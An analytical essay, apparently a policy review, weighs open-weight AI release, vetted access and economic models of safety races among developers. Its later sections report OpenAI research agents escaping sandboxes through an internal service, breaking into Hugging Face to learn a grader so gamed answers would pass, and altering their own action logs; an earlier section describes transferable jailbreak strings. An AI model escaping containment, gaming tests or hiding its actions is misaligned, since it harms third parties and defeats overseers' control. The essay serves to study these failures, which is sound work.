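Some research needs more than a model's weights. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) describes researchers who added new information to the training data of Ai2's OLMo and observed how the model memorised or forgot it. This required the full training data and copies of the model saved during training.

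Other safety research needs only access to a hosted model. *Unpredictable Safety* (Bugaud, 2026) tested five open models and found that their willingness to help with harmful requests varied widely by subject. Mistral Nemo 12B supplied surveillance designs every time but helped with trafficking in only 26.7% of cases. Bugaud then used an ordinary GitHub product to test five closed models and found the same pattern at lower levels.

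In 2023, Seger and colleagues doubted that publishing the largest models would help interpretability much, because the methods couldn't yet handle such models and many outside researchers lacked the computers to run them. This objection is weaker now. Casper and colleagues, who include Seger, credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with enabling independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. But the cost of hardware is still an obstacle for models as large as Kimi K3.

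Research on open models can also reveal weaknesses in closed ones. Seger and colleagues describe how researchers used the weights of two open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 2, to calculate strings of characters that, when added to a harmful request, made the model comply. The method also worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude. The developers of those models could then improve their defences, but attackers could also use the method. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) therefore warns that openness may reduce the safety of all models, not just the open ones.

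A developer could allow most of this research without publishing anything. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes "white-box" access, in which evaluators can see a model's internal activity and fine-tune it in their own way. They could work on the developer's premises or through a special interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers. The developer would still have to trust the evaluators, because anyone who sees enough internal activity may be able to reconstruct parts of the model.

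The main loss would be independence, because the developer would decide who gets access, which experiments they may run and when the access ends. Seger and colleagues worry that a company could choose a friendly auditor, and they suggest that a body representing several groups should decide who gets research access. That would be fairer, but a student with an odd idea and no reputation would still have to persuade a committee, whereas anyone could download R1. A staged release hinders research less, provided the developer eventually releases the weights, though fewer people study the newest models until then.

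### Checking what developers say

Open weights let outsiders test a developer's claims without its cooperation. CAISI could run GLM-5.2 on its own servers, where Z.ai could neither see the questions nor change the model between tests. It found that GLM-5.2 did worse on a private coding test than Z.ai's own comparison had suggested. Anyone who doubts a finding like this can retest exactly the same model even years later, whereas the provider of a hosted model may have changed or retired it by then. Tse and colleagues add that testers can attack an open model with the same tools a real attacker would use.

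But outsiders can't use weights alone to confirm what a developer says about training. They can measure how well Kimi K3.1 Pro hacks, but they can't check what material Moonshot removed from the training data or test the version trained on that material, because Moonshot has published neither.

Outsiders have also found serious faults in closed models. According to Casper and colleagues, OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update of GPT-4o after outside testers found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Findings about a closed model are easier to act on, though testers may learn more about an open one.

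Companies can invite more scrutiny by paying for reports of safety problems. Seger and colleagues describe an early OpenAI trial that drew over 1,500 submissions about ChatGPT but apparently revealed few problems that OpenAI's own testers had missed. The researchers were unsure how much the lack of access to a model's internals limits testers.

A staged release is probably better than immediate publication for finding faults, because vetted testers test the model first and everyone else can check the result once the weights are out. Permanently restricted access is worse unless someone other than the developer picks the testers and those testers are free to publish what they find.

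### Defence without a provider's permission

The best-known example of an open model helping a defender came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. Hugging Face wanted to use AI to work out what had happened from a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder. It first tried leading models through commercial services, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company then ran the open model GLM-5.2 on its own servers and did in hours what would usually take days. The stolen passwords and keys mentioned in the log stayed on the company's systems during this analysis.

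Hugging Face hosts open models, so it benefits from this story, but other sources support parts of it. OpenAI (2026) confirmed that Hugging Face was already reconstructing the attack with open models when the two companies made contact. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that the closed models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and that they refused "a large part" of the work. The claim about how much time GLM-5.2 saved comes only from Hugging Face.

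Vetted access might have solved the problem of refusals. OpenAI runs a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives approved defenders access to its models for security work, but OpenAI admitted Hugging Face only after the breach. If Hugging Face had joined earlier, it might have used an OpenAI model for the analysis. But it would then have sent its evidence, including stolen credentials, to OpenAI without yet knowing that OpenAI's own models had carried out the attack.

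Still, vetting has an important advantage over publishing a model, because a provider that checks who its customers are can help investigators without helping attackers. Hugging Face says the safeguards could not distinguish the two, since both may submit the same malicious code. GLM-5.2 was useful because it refuses so few requests, which is also why criminals were interested in it. Small organisations might not get approval themselves, but a hospital, for example, could hire an approved security company.

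A defender who relies on a hosted model can also lose access when they need it, because of a network failure, a policy change or a government order. Willison mentions that the US government banned Claude Fable in June 2026. A downloaded model avoids this risk, but it has to be set up in advance. Hugging Face advises other organisations to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack, though it says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

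So vetted access can't replace private use, but it can provide most of the rest of this benefit if defenders are approved before they need help.

### Keeping power over AI from concentrating

A company or government that had the most capable AI to itself could gain power that nobody else could check. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* lists uneven access to advanced models as one way this could happen. Seger, now at the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, calls preventing such concentration the clearest argument for open models, according to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that a few dominant providers could shape regulation to keep out new competitors.

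One argument for open release is that it protects individuals' privacy. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, Gladstein (2026) imagines a dissident planning a protest with an AI assistant. If she uses a hosted model, the company can read her plans, and her government may be able to demand them. A model on her own laptop keeps them private. It also doesn't require a credit card from a bank the company trusts, which many people under authoritarian governments don't have. Gladstein, who helps activists use AI through the Human Rights Foundation, admits that models small enough for a phone are still too weak to run the personal agents that activists need.

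Governments have similar concerns. Ukraine is building its national language model on Google's open-weight Gemma, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source* (2026). Ukraine can adapt its copy of Gemma to its own needs, and Google can't take that copy back.

Open weights spread power only to a limited extent, because running the models takes chips, and the Tony Blair Institute notes that a few companies and countries still control chips and cloud services. Someone with a thousand times as many chips can run roughly a thousand times as many copies of the same model. Publishing a model can also increase the influence of the country it comes from. The institute cites Huawei, which has marketed DeepSeek's models as part of its cloud services in Africa. Repressive governments can also download open models and use them for surveillance. And since open models trail the best closed ones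 by months, a leading company keeps some advantage even if everything is eventually published.

Vetted access does little to solve this problem, because it lets the most powerful organisations decide who else may use the technology. Seger and colleagues suggest democratic oversight of how companies develop and share AI, which could restrain a company in a well-governed country but would not help the dissident. A staged release preserves more of the benefit, as long as the developer can't postpone the last stage indefinitely.

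The dissident wants help with planning and writing, and a model can be good at both without being able to break into government networks. Developers could therefore publish many useful models while withholding the most dangerous ones, and Özcan and colleagues propose tying openness to demonstrated safety in this way. But the withheld models would probably include the most capable ones, so this approach would not prevent a monopoly on the most capable AI.

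### The comparison with open-source software

Supporters often compare open models to open-source software such as Linux, where a large community of programmers finds and fixes flaws. Even for software, public code does not guarantee security. In 2021, a flaw in Log4j, a small open-source program for keeping records, put governments, banks and critical infrastructure around the world at risk.

Weights are much harder to read than code, which weakens the comparison between AI and Linux. A programmer who finds a mistake in Linux can change the faulty line, but nobody can identify the weights in Kimi K3 that would make it help a criminal. *Weight Oracles* explores whether a language model could learn to read another network's weights and answer questions about it, such as which inputs would cause a certain behaviour. Programmers can answer many such questions about Linux by reading its code.

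Seger and colleagues compare the two cases using Shevlane and Dafoe's questions for judging whether publishing something helps attackers or defenders more.

| Question | Flaw in ordinary software | Flaw in an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers find the flaw without publication? | Often, because flaws are fairly easy to find | Less often, because the weights help them a great deal |
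| How hard is it to develop a fix? | Usually fairly easy | Often slow and expensive |
| Does the fix work? | Usually completely | Often only partly |
| Does the fix reach users? | Often through automatic updates | Only if the people who hold copies install it |

They tentatively conclude that publishing highly capable models will help attackers more than publishing software does. The first row is out of date in one respect, because AI now helps both attackers and defenders find software flaws much faster. The slow repairs after Project Glasswing also show that software fixes don't always arrive quickly either.

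Users also have less reason to install a fix for a model than a security update for a phone, which protects the phone's owner. An update that makes a model refuse more requests mainly protects other people and limits what the user can do. Seger and colleagues give the example of someone who uses an image generator to make nude art and would rather keep the old version than install one that refuses.

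People often replace their AI models because new ones are more capable, and any new safeguards come with the upgrade. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) hopes that American developers could spread better safeguards around the world by building them into new open models. This could reduce accidents at banks and hospitals, which don't want to remove the safeguards, but it would do less to stop criminals.

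The comparison with Linux works best for the ordinary code around a model, such as filters, testing tools and the programs that run agents. Programmers can inspect and repair this code in the same way, and a developer can publish it without publishing any weights.

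## What do economic models say about competition and safety?

Spreading AI among more developers limits the power of any one of them, but it also creates more competitors, who may push each other to be less careful. Economists study this with models, which are simplified descriptions of firms that each choose what is best for themselves. They can use a model to work out when a firm would gain from cutting corners, but not to establish whether real companies do so. A model's solution is usually an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no firm can gain by changing its own choice alone.

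### A simple race

The following example is the author's own and does not come from a published study. Several equal firms compete to build a very profitable AI system, and only one can win. Each firm divides its effort between speed and safety. If a firm puts a share x of its effort into speed, its chance of winning is proportional to x, and if it wins, it causes a disaster with probability x. It earns a prize worth 1 if it wins without a disaster, and otherwise nothing. When there are n firms and all the others choose y, a firm that chooses x can expect to earn

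x / (x + (n − 1)y) × (1 − x).

The part before the multiplication sign is the firm's chance of winning, and the part after it is the chance that a win is safe. Suppose all firms start with the same x. If one firm then raises its x by 1%, its chance of winning rises by about (n − 1)/n percent, while the chance that a win is safe falls by about x/(1 − x) percent. The firm stops speeding up when these are equal:

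(n − 1)/n = x/(1 − x), so x = (n − 1)/(2n − 1).

This gives x = 1/3 for two firms and 3/7, or about 43%, for four. Since all firms choose the same x, it is also the overall chance of disaster. Adding firms raises that chance because a firm that wins a quarter of the time has more to gain from extra speed than one that wins half the time. The increase levels off, though, and the chance never exceeds one half.

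If two firms both stayed at 1%, each could expect to earn about 0.50 instead of 0.33. But if one firm stays at 1%, its rival does best by choosing 9%, which earns it about 0.82. The cautious firm's best reply to 9% is 22%, the rival's best reply to that is 30%, and so on up to 33%. This race to the bottom stops well before the firms give up on safety altogether.

The result depends on the assumptions that only the winner earns anything and that all effort spent on speed is taken away from safety. The example also leaves out reasons to hurry other than competition, so a single firm would put almost no effort into speed, even though a real monopolist would still want its revenue sooner.

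### Rivals, hostility and knowledge of each other's progress

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a similar race between teams that differ in skill. Each team's skill is a random number between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of skill minus safety finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures hostility between teams. A team with e = 0 doesn't care which team succeeds, while one with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

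Suppose no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is 1/n of the time. The gain and the loss are equal when

s × e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en).

If this value is greater than 1, the teams choose full safety. Adding teams lowers safety because each team becomes less likely to win, and so less likely to be harmed by its own risk-taking, while the gain from skipping a precaution stays the same.

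Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own skill and for teams that know everyone's. When μ is 2, the largest possible difference in skill matters twice as much as dropping every precaution. The table gives the chance of disaster in that case, calculated from their formulas.

| Teams | Hostility e | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows every team's |
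|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0% | 36% | 39% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 50% | 60% | 61% |

In this model, disaster is more likely when teams are more hostile to each other, when there are more of them and, more surprisingly, when they know each other's skill. If everyone knows every team's skill, the leader's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by e, the level of hostility. A leader with a close rival must therefore cut safety to stay in front, while teams that don't know any team's skill can't react to a close race.

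Adding teams can lower the risk instead of raising it. When each team knows only its own skill, with μ at 4 and e at 0.5, going from two teams to four lowers the risk from 4.7% to 3.1%. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against three others than against one.

The result about knowledge depends on teams choosing their level of safety only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. When the danger is low, both firms race. When it is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the leader pauses to let safety research catch up. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible. Secrecy makes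 restraint harder, because a firm that can hide its progress can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

Another 2026 paper, Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, considers firms that can stop but can't restart. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, there is a limit to how far they will go. If they find out too slowly, both may continue until a disaster happens. Trust also matters, because a firm that thinks its rival will never stop has little reason to stop first. At medium levels of trust, faster news has a drawback, because a firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first.

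AI companies release new models every few months and can see what their rivals release, so economic models in which firms react to each other seem more realistic on this point. But Fudenberg and Koh's results apply to two firms that know how dangerous their technology is. Real developers disagree about the danger, and one that thinks it is low may race when another would pause.

### Racing at a loss

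*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race in which a catastrophe would harm all firms, whichever one caused it. In the simple race, by contrast, a firm that loses doesn't care whether the winner causes a disaster. The firms are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows development.

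Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that dividing the same total resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. They also find that when the number of firms passes a critical level, the expected value of reaching AGI changes from positive to negative for the firms, but they race anyway. Dziuda explained in an article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a firm that left the race would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by someone else, so it might as well stay and try to win.

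The simple race also has a critical number of firms if a disaster costs every firm an amount D. The equilibrium then becomes

x = (n − 1)/(2n − 1 + nD).

The table shows the results when D is 1, so that a disaster costs each firm as much as the prize is worth.

| Firms | Chance of disaster | Expected gain or loss for each firm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 |
| 4 | 27% | −0.09 |

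With four firms, each would be better off if nobody had raced. But a firm that quits while the others continue at the same speed can expect to lose 0.27, because it still faces the danger but can no longer win the prize. The critical number is three only because of the values chosen for this example. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also account for how long AGI takes to arrive.

The shared danger makes firms more careful. With two firms, it lowers the chance of disaster from 33% to 20%. Each firm would be even more careful if it also counted the harm to its rival. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" in which firms deploy as fast as they can at an expected loss, and argues that making the shared catastrophe larger would not restrain them. Fudenberg and Koh, by contrast, find that a large enough danger does restrain firms. The disagreement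 seems to depend on whether a firm can reduce the danger by holding back. If a rival will deploy an equally dangerous system anyway, the catastrophe harms the firm equally whether or not it deploys first, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect its decision. But holding back does reduce the danger if the rival responds by slowing down too.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. Below the critical number of firms, the extra resources can still reduce the risk of catastrophe because firms put some of them into safety, but above that number they increase the risk. Limiting every firm's computing power could therefore make catastrophe more likely in an industry with few firms.

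A firm may gain by committing itself to caution. In the simple race with two firms and D equal to 0, if one firm bound itself to a risk of 28%, its rival would choose 32%. Both firms could then expect to earn slightly more than if both chose 33%, and the chance of disaster would fall from 33% to 30%. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a credible commitment can leave all the firms better off, because rivals slow down in response.

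### How much does the prize matter?

Firms in these models hurry because they want the prize for being first and because they ignore part of the danger they create for others. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to separate these causes. In its model, three labs start with AI that can automate AI engineering and race toward AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to use to make its models more capable, while the share for safety research stays at 5%. Going slower gives safety research more time, which usually reduces the danger.

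A lab has to decide whether another month of delay is worth it. In equilibrium, it accepts the delay only if the month reduces the danger by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here N is the number of labs and r is the monthly discount rate, which measures how much less a lab values money that arrives a month later. π is the prize's share of what the industry stands to gain, and κ measures how much a month's lead improves a lab's odds of winning the prize. With three labs, a discount rate of 0.25%, κ of 0.075 and π of one half, the result is about 8.3%. A reduction of only 0.25% would be enough if one rule set the same speed for all the labs to maximise their joint gain, because no lab could win the prize by speeding up and the speed would be chosen with all of the danger taken into account. The racing labs therefore finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, compared with 69 months and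 6% under the rule.

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that the labs would race at the assumed speed. The calculation therefore shows how strong the incentive to be first would have to be for labs to race that fast. The figures are not forecasts, and the calculation can't test whether real labs would behave this way.

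It is also hard to say how much of the danger comes from the prize for arriving early, because the answer depends on which cause Gan removes first. If Gan first removes the prize, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the total reduction under the rule. If Gan first makes each lab count all the danger it creates, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the prize accounts for only the remaining 39% of the reduction. The two causes reinforce each other, because a lab that counts only a third of the danger it creates will take three times as much risk for the same improvement in its odds.

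In Gan's model, more labs also generally mean more danger. The chance of catastrophe is 53% with two labs and 81% with four. Gan assumes here that an extra lab adds no danger of its own if all labs go at the same speed. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger, each may slow down as more join, but the total danger still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

Gan is less optimistic than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues about the effect of one firm's caution. In Gan's model, when three labs are moving at the same speed and one slows down a little, the other two also slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab would have without it. If the prize is worth less, they speed up.

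### Deploying early or learning from a rival

The races above end when one competitor wins, but AI companies usually release one product after another and can sometimes withdraw a bad one. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) therefore models two firms that each choose whether to deploy a product now or test it first and deploy it later. Deployment reveals whether the product is safe, and if it isn't, the firm withdraws it and pays for part of the damage. If only one firm deploys early and its product is safe, that firm keeps more than half the market after the other enters.

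Suppose each firm's product has a 10% chance of being unsafe. A safe product earns $1 billion per period if it has the market to itself, while an unsafe one costs its maker $10 billion. Deploying without further tests then loses an average of $100 million in the first period:

0.9 × $1 billion − 0.1 × $10 billion = −$100 million.

If both firms deploy early, they split the market and the loss, so each loses $50 million. Suppose also that tests always detect an unsafe product, and that the products are so similar that either both are safe or neither is. The firms' combined profit would then be highest if both tested before deploying, but each can gain by deploying before the other. With these numbers, Choi and colleagues' formulas give the following results.

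| First firm's share of the later market | Gain from being first | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | $135 million | Both deploy early |
| 60% | $90 million | Both deploy early, or both wait |
| 55% | $45 million | Both wait |

In the middle row, a firm that deployed early alone would lose $100 million to gain $90 million, so it would rather wait. But if it expects its rival to deploy early, it would lose only $50 million by doing the same, and would avoid falling behind. Both firms may therefore rush because each expects the other to, even though both would earn more by waiting.

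A race is more likely because the products are similar. If one firm's product turns out to be safe, the other's probably will too, and the firms will then have to share the later market. This makes a head start worth more.

Similar products can also have the opposite effect when tests are unreliable. Suppose tests catch only half of unsafe products and the first firm keeps 55% of the later market. If neither firm deploys early, each can expect to earn $75 million over the two periods. A firm that deploys early alone can expect $395 million, so one firm will want to go first. Its rival can then expect $405 million if it waits, slightly more than the $400 million it can expect if it also deploys early, because waiting lets it learn from the first firm's experience without risking an accident of its own.

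Sometimes each firm waits for the other to go first, even though they would earn more in total by deploying early. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry because it lowers the firms' combined profits, but it may be good for everyone else. If an accident could do enough harm to society, and later benefits don't count for much more than earlier ones, Choi and colleagues find that society does best when neither firm deploys early.

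A firm benefits from learning this way only if it can withdraw an unsafe product. A developer can't withdraw a model after publishing its weights, although a rival that waited can still learn from what went wrong. Rivals also need to see the accident and survive it, so this kind of learning works better for faulty products than for catastrophes.

### When competition makes firms safer

Competition can improve safety if customers can tell which products are safer and switch to them. Suppose a company could save $10 million by skipping some tests, but its customers would find out. If it has no competitors, it might lose only $5 million in sales, so it would skip the tests. If customers can switch to a safer product, it might lose $30 million, so it would run them.

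In the simple race, buyers who reward safety can affect safety more than the number of firms does. Suppose buyers prefer a firm that is both fast and safe, so that a firm's chance of winning is proportional to x(1 − x) instead of x. With D equal to 0, the equilibrium x falls from 33% to 25% for two firms and from 43% to 30% for four. Four firms whose buyers can judge safety are therefore less dangerous, at 30%, than two firms whose buyers can't, at 33%.

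*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should lead AI companies to invest considerably in preventing many kinds of accident, because safety is often part of a product's quality. A business won't keep paying for a model that invents facts or deletes its files. But the paper also argues that AI companies neglect research on rare catastrophes, because customers have less reason to pay for protection when most of the victims would be other people. Some customers, such as criminals who want help with hacking, prefer a less safe product.

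Making firms pay for the harm they cause can help where customers don't. If a firm in the simple race has to pay a penalty as large as the prize when it causes a disaster, the equilibrium x is halved, to 17% for two firms and 21% for four. Choi and colleagues calculate how much an unsafe product should cost its maker. If it does damage H to society, and a safe product brings consumers C dollars of benefit for each dollar of profit, a single firm has the right incentive when its liability is

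H / (1 + C).

For example, if the damage is $60 billion and consumers gain $2 for each dollar of profit, the firm should pay $20 billion. Making it pay for all the damage would discourage useful products, because the firm doesn't receive all of their benefits. With two firms, even the correct liability may not be enough, since each still wants to get ahead of the other. Choi and colleagues therefore also suggest reducing the advantage of being first, for instance by supporting open-weight models. Liability is also limited because a company can't pay more for a catastrophe than the company is worth.

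### Which assumptions can be checked?

The models disagree partly because they start from different assumptions, some of which are easier to check than others.

| Assumption | Why it matters | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Being first is very valuable | It gives firms a reason to race | See whether customers stay when a rival releases a better or cheaper model |
| Speed comes at the expense of safety | Otherwise a race need not reduce safety | Compare staff, computing power and testing time before and after a rival's release |
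| Firms know how far their rivals have got | It can provoke a race or help firms restrain each other | Measure how long companies use new models internally before announcing them |
| Different firms' products have the same faults | It makes a head start more valuable but lets firms learn from each other | Test whether the same attacks work on several companies' models |
| Customers notice safety problems | It lets competition reward safety | See whether companies lose business after an incident |
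| Disaster has a particular probability | It affects whether shared danger restrains firms | No direct check before a disaster happens |

There is some evidence that different AI models share faults. For example, Seger and colleagues described attack strings that worked on both open and closed models. This suggests that AI companies can learn from each other's failures, though their models may not share every kind of fault.

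It is harder to check whether companies move faster by doing less safety work, because outsiders rarely see how they divide their resources. Some work, such as training a model to follow instructions more reliably, can also make a model both safer and more useful. Choi and colleagues leave spending on safety out of their economic model, so they can explain early deployment but not how much effort a firm puts into making its product safe.

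The value of being first probably matters most, and the evidence on it is mixed. Open models now trail the best closed ones by only a few months, so a lead based on a better model may not last long. But Choi and colleagues point out that a leading company can use customer data to improve its product and its best internal models to build their successors. Customers may also hesitate to leave an AI assistant that has learned their habits. Firms have a strong reason to deploy before they finish testing if these advantages let an early leader stay ahead, but they lose much less by waiting if customers switch easily.

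## Does competition make developers test less and release sooner?

The Next Web reported in November that OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, but made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. Fortune reported in December that OpenAI's annualized revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months, though the company says it is growing rapidly. A company that loses money at this rate depends on investors, who compare it with its rivals. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, August 2026) reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public.

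Many people who work at AI companies think competition makes it hard to be careful. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 of them signed a petition asking the US government to back an international way to slow AI development. They said no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The signatories are in a good position to know, but their statement also suits their employers, because it's hard to blame a company for not slowing down if competition prevents it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the petition's wording.

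### From six months to a few days

OpenAI gave testers up to six months with GPT-4 before releasing it in 2023. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that staff and outside groups had recently had only days to test OpenAI's models, the newest of which was o3. Testing had also become less thorough, with fewer resources, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), Investing.com's summary of the report. The newspaper's sources linked the hurry to rivals such as Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. One tester called the change "reckless". OpenAI replied that it still put safety first, using automated tools and testing versions close to the final model, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*.

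OpenAI's defence has some merit. The first time a team tests whether a model will help with biological weapons, it has to write the questions, find experts to grade the answers and agree on what counts as dangerous. It may then be able to rerun the same questions on the next model in an afternoon.

The length of testing also depends on when the count starts. In a submission to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI said that more than 100 outside testers had access to versions of GPT-4o for several months before its launch in 2024. But Windows Central describes a report that OpenAI's own safety team had little time to test the same model, and that the company sent invitations to the launch party before the team ran its tests. Both accounts could be true, because the outside testers worked with unfinished versions.

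Automation helps most with faults that a computer can recognise. If a fault appears in a fraction p of conversations, the chance of missing it in n test conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when n is about 3/p, so a tester needs about 30,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of finding a fault that appears once in 10,000. Twenty people who each hold 50 conversations a day would need 30 days, while a program with enough computing power could finish within hours.

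Automation is much less useful for dangers nobody has thought of, because someone has to notice a danger before anyone can write a test for it. Windows Central cites a person familiar with GPT-4's testing who said that some dangerous abilities turned up only two months into the testing. Some tests also can't be made much faster. If a model can work on one task for three days, a tester who wants to see the result has to wait three days, however many copies are running.

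The drop in testing time from six months to a few days therefore doesn't measure how much worse testing became. The reports of less thorough testing are more worrying, because automation could explain why tests took less time and fewer people, but not why people close to the work thought the tests had got worse. Competition is the most likely explanation, though the evidence for it comes from anonymous sources at one company.

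### Outside testers in July 2026

Some outside testers were still complaining about short deadlines in July 2026. They said they had far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Their organisations want better access to models, and some sell testing, so they have an interest in complaining. But they also described a limit that makes the complaint more credible. A developer often gives them a single connection to the model, which they share with other testers and which allows a limited number of requests. At 2,000 conversations a day, the 30,000 tests in the example above would take 15 days even if fully automated, so automation can't make up for a short deadline under such a limit.

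Other problems would exist even if developers had no rivals. Large tests use a lot of computing power, and models increasingly detect when someone is testing them. Good tests of hacking are also expensive to write. A client asked the testing company EquiStamp for a harder version of a popular test, using serious unpublished security flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that the Russian and North Korean governments are among the other bidders.

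Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the testing organisation METR, attributed much of the problem to companies giving access voluntarily. Testers have to stay on good terms with the company, so they can't easily insist on another two weeks. Competition gives the company a reason to refuse, and it has no obligation to agree. Removing either the competition or the freedom to refuse might lengthen the tests. A developer that is losing money could afford to wait longer if it knew that its rivals had to wait too.

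### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 is harder to blame on a rushed release, because the model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. In May and June OpenAI was training several such models to work as agents. They ran in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and many had no permission to use the internet or contact other agents. But they could install software through Artifactory, a service on OpenAI's network that had internet access. The agents discovered they could leave messages for each other in Artifactory and make it send requests to the internet for them.

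OpenAI then tested some of its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a secret piece of text. Of these tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some may be impossible. The table combines the account in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) with details from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

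| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left messages in Artifactory and reached the internet | One team noticed both in late May |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to Artifactory | A security tool raised an alert, but on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue |
| 4–8 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it stopped working | Opened a security incident, rebuilt the service and restarted the evaluations |
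| 8 July | Set up a new message board and got back onto the internet | Did not notice |
| 10–13 July | Used leaked passwords and unknown flaws to break into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 19 July | Gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters | Received an alert and began stopping the evaluations |
| 20–21 July | | Linked its agents to the breach and announced it |

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, to study how the agents behaved between 7 and 13 July. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the two organisations identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. METR and Redwood found that the agents already knew how to produce the secret text without solving the tasks. The agents broke into Hugging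 Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, so that they could make it accept their answers as honest ones. OpenAI had first said that they were looking for the test's solutions. The agents also tampered with the records of their own actions. None of this improved their scores, because OpenAI was using a simpler scoring program that didn't check how an agent had got its answer.

The technical causes are fairly clear. OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around broken tools or copying an answer, which probably made them more likely to try the same things here. The agents also had far more computing power for reasoning than customers can buy, so they could keep attempting impossible tasks.

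It is less clear why OpenAI didn't stop them. It had turned off the filters that block hacking requests, which makes sense in a test of how well a model can hack. But it could have monitored the agents' written reasoning without affecting the test. OpenAI already did this for many of its training runs, and it later calculated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Running the monitors takes computing power, so OpenAI may have left them off to save money, or it may have overlooked them.

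The decisions of late June and early July also have more than one possible explanation. A company in a hurry would be reluctant to stop an evaluation because of a strange alert. But OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board that another team had seen in May, and that could also happen at a company with no rivals. Anthropic's models also got into outside systems during tests, after the company accidentally gave them internet access, and Meta reported something similar. Competitive pressure could explain the accidents at all three companies, but so could the difficulty of containing models that are good at hacking.

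The best evidence that competition contributed to the problem comes from OpenAI's statements that fixing it slowed the company's work. OpenAI first said that it was tightening controls "at the cost of research velocity", and in August it described significant costs and delays. These statements support the assumption in economic models of racing that more safety means less speed. They don't show that anyone at OpenAI skipped a particular precaution because of a rival.

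### What OpenAI did next

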